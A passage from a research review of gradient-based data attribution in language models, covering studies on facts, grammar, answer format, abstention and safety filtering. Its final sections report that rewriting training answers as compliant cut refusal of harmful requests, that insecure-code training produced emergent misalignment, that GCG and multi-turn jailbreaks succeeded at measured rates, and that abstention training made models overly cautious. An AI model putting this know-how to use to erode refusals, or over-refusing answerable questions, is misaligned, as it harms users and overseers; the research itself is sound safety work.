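Facts were harder to remove. For each fact, the filter deleted sentences that mentioned both of its names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one of them if that name was uncommon. This lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia. The attribution test used only the facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, of which there were only 52 for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. Since Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single random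 seed, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The table gives the highest share of top-ten sentences with the target property for any attribution method:

| Property | Best attribution method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | Up to 51% | Worse |
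| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods. It did best on all four grammatical patterns and was a close second to TrackStar on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a curvature correction improves attribution, although all three methods used compressed gradients and the largest model was only the size of GPT-2 medium.

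An investigator often has the model's output but no incorrect counterpart, so Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the ranking with the correct sentence alone. The results were similar for facts, questions and sentences with "there", but the subtraction was essential for reflexives such as "himself" and for words that need a negation.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the property. For the choice between "himself" and "herself", they included sentences similar to "The boy hurt his knee", which also link a pronoun to a boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to unit-length scaling, which keeps long passages from dominating TrackStar's results but also gives a single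 mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

### Sentences that teach a pattern without containing it

A related sentence might have helped the model learn, or it might only resemble sentences that did. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by retraining. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and trained the model again from the same starting weights.

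In all 15 patterns and all five models, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the selected sentences did. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other pattern by a median of only 0.3.

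These sentences shared structure with the pattern more than they shared words with the test sentences. Dai and colleagues counted how many of the structural conditions in each pattern's filter a sentence met. For the 11 patterns where this count could vary, the selected sentences met 1.3 to 62 times as many conditions as random sentences, with a median of 4.7. Their word overlap with the test sentences was at most a third higher than that of random sentences. For the pattern that concerns the choice between "her" and "herself" inside a clause beginning with "that", the selected sentences included "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him."

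Sentences without the target pattern may therefore be genuine hits, and the precision figures for grammar may understate how many of the top sentences mattered. Dai and colleagues did not study facts, so it is unclear whether a sentence that mentions only Warsaw helps a model learn the capital of Poland.

For the five patterns with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence. However, those sentences were chosen at random and the indirect ones by influence, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general.

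The largest falls were mostly on patterns the models had barely learned, including one they got right only 31% of the time. The test sentences come from templates with a small vocabulary, so part of the effect on such patterns may be a shift in the models' preferences about the templates. The researchers also did not check by hand whether the filters had missed any direct examples. Even so, the results are good evidence that high scores can identify a group of sentences that matters, including sentences an investigator would not have thought to look for, though they don't validate the score of any single sentence.

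### Answer format and subject matter

Two examples can also have similar gradients because they share a format. In ordinary datasets, the effect of format is hard to separate from that of subject, because tests of factual knowledge, for instance, are often multiple choice. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different formats in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*.

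They took five sets of questions, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and code, and put each into seven answer formats. These were of three kinds: true-or-false or yes-or-no judgements, choices among four labelled options, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. For each of the 35 datasets, they computed the gradients of 64 answers and compared them with those from the other datasets.

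Individual gradients are noisy, which lowers the average cosine similarity between two datasets even if they push the model in the same general direction. Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the similarity within each dataset:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine similarity between examples from $A$ and examples from $B$, and $c_A$ is the average between different examples within $A$. For example, if the average is 0.1 within each dataset and 0.04 between them, the corrected value is 0.4.

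Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, datasets with the same format but different questions had a corrected similarity near 0.4. Datasets with the same questions but formats from different classes had a similarity near zero, no higher than for datasets with nothing in common. This ranking held from the earliest pretraining checkpoints to the finished chat models.

The experiment's design probably makes this result more extreme. Only the answer produces a gradient, and in a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the gradient reflects little of the question's subject. The researchers also used plain gradients and did not test TrackStar's correction for shared templates, which is meant to suppress this kind of resemblance.

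The correlations that Ruis and colleagues reported between mathematical questions are less open to this objection. They repeated their analysis with control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. After reading individual cases, they attributed most of the original correlation to the procedure and some to the formatting of the steps.

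Format also affects data selection. Kim and colleagues examined what LESS, the method for choosing instruction-tuning data, picked for three tests. The pool it chose from contained no data from those tests. For a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the share of examples with letter answers was 3.7 times as high among the picks as in the pool. The ratio was 2.4 for step-by-step answers on a reasoning test, and 1.9 for short answers on a test with short answers.

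Xia and colleagues had argued that LESS finds examples of the necessary reasoning skills. Some of its benefit may instead come from practice in the right answer format, which can also improve test scores. Kim and colleagues did not retrain on data matched for format, so it is unknown how much of the benefit comes from format.

### Where a text search does as well

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to find out what makes attribution fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so that the model could only have learned the answers from the fine-tuning documents. Each fact appeared in $N$ differently worded documents, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 50. The score is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that rank in the top $N$.

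As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods never reached 0.35. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents that imitate the query's wording but concern irrelevant functions. The distractors reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero and lowered EK-FAC's. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

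BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the words in the rules were distinctive and appeared in both the query and the right documents. Shared words also explain why it beat every gradient-based method at finding sentences with "himself" or "herself" and, in the C4 experiment by Chang and colleagues, at finding the passages that state a fact. It did worse on facts in the test by Sindlinger and colleagues, where subtracting the score for the incorrect sentence left only the name in the answer to search for. A sentence with that name alone therefore scored about as high as one with both names. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked by the score for the correct sentence alone. Text search also works less well when the useful texts share a structure with the query but few of its words, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

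Redundancy can justify a low score for each document, but it doesn't explain why irrelevant documents ranked higher. Yu and colleagues trace that to two features of the scores. The usual loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the token that states it with a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ is 0.01 and the token contributes almost nothing. Dropping this factor and using the negative log-odds restores the token's contribution. A document's score also averages over all its tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the fact, so Yu and colleagues average only the ten tokens with the highest scores.

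The two changes work best together. For a plain dot product, with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and distractors, the results were:

| Tokens used | Usual loss | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The new score no longer estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight, because it leaves out the factor $1-p$, which is part of the training gradient. It is better suited to finding texts the model has already learned.

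Yu and colleagues also tested it by retraining on an older fact-tracing benchmark. With negative log-odds, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8%. With both changes, the drop increased from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. Averaging only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so the best number of tokens seems to depend on how the evidence is spread within a document.

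### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example got more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these estimates on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and scored the examples with EK-FAC. From each ranking, they took the 1,600 examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to weaken it most.

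They then retrained the models after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or replacing only its answers. Some replacement answers were refusals, while others expressed willingness to comply.

Deletion and extra weight had weak, unstable effects. They did not reliably beat the same changes to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Other weights did not help either. Rewriting the answers had much larger effects. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained after the researchers replaced answers with ones that declined:

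| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Predicted to strengthen, rewritten | Predicted to weaken, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also became somewhat too cautious. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 70.7% or 67.7%, depending on which group was rewritten.

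Changing the weight of training examples tests the influence scores directly, and the scores did poorly on this test, possibly because the other 97.5% of the data contained enough similar examples to teach the same behaviour. Rewriting the answers succeeded, but that doesn't confirm that the scores predict accurately, because a new answer produces a different gradient from the one that was scored.

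The rewriting shows that both ends of the ranking contain relevant questions. Many of these questions were hard or impossible to answer, even where the original answer did not indicate this. In OLMo2-1B, rewriting examples chosen by influence had a larger lasting effect than rewriting those chosen by TRAK, gradient similarity, loss or the model's internal representation of unanswerability.

Refusals of harmful requests showed the same contrast. On one safety test, OLMo2-7B scored 84.1% after training on the original data and between 80.6% and 86.3% whenever examples were deleted or their weight was doubled. Replacing answers with compliant ones lowered the score to 41.6% for the examples predicted to strengthen refusal and to 63.1% for random examples. Much of the damage therefore came from the new answers, and the choice of examples added to it.

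### Filtering out data that weakens safety

Deletion can work when it covers more of the data. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can make a model easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used SimpleLoRIF to look for the examples responsible. This reduced version of LoRIF leaves out the curvature correction and computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks. It processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

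The researchers first tried the method on emergent misalignment, using two models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for the Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for the Qwen model, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

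They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers from another dataset, and trained four models on the rest. The next table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
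|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

For Qwen, the attack's success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, or 22% of its original value. The filtered data also gave the lowest success rates for a subtler attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The models' general abilities changed little. An earlier gradient-based filter, which compares examples with both safe and unsafe answers, did worse in all four models.

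The random removals show that the benefit didn't come simply from training on less data. The scores came from a separate Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so they can't measure how each example affected the four models during their own training. They can still be used to filter out a kind of data that tends to weaken safety.

It is less clear what the removed examples have in common. In one mathematics subset, the filter removed examples with Python error messages about 1.7 times as often as others. In another subset, it was more likely to remove simple requests to write a Python function. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct tasks may teach a habit of complying immediately, but they call these patterns only suggestive.

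The filter also removed 39% of a subset about harmful requests, including some examples whose answer was a plain refusal. A refusal seems unlikely to make a model less safe, so these examples may have scored high because they resemble the unsafe answers in topic or form. Reddy and colleagues did not compare their filter with a text search or with a selection matched for format. Removing this 20% as a group and retraining improved safety, but the experiment does not show which features of the removed examples had done the harm.
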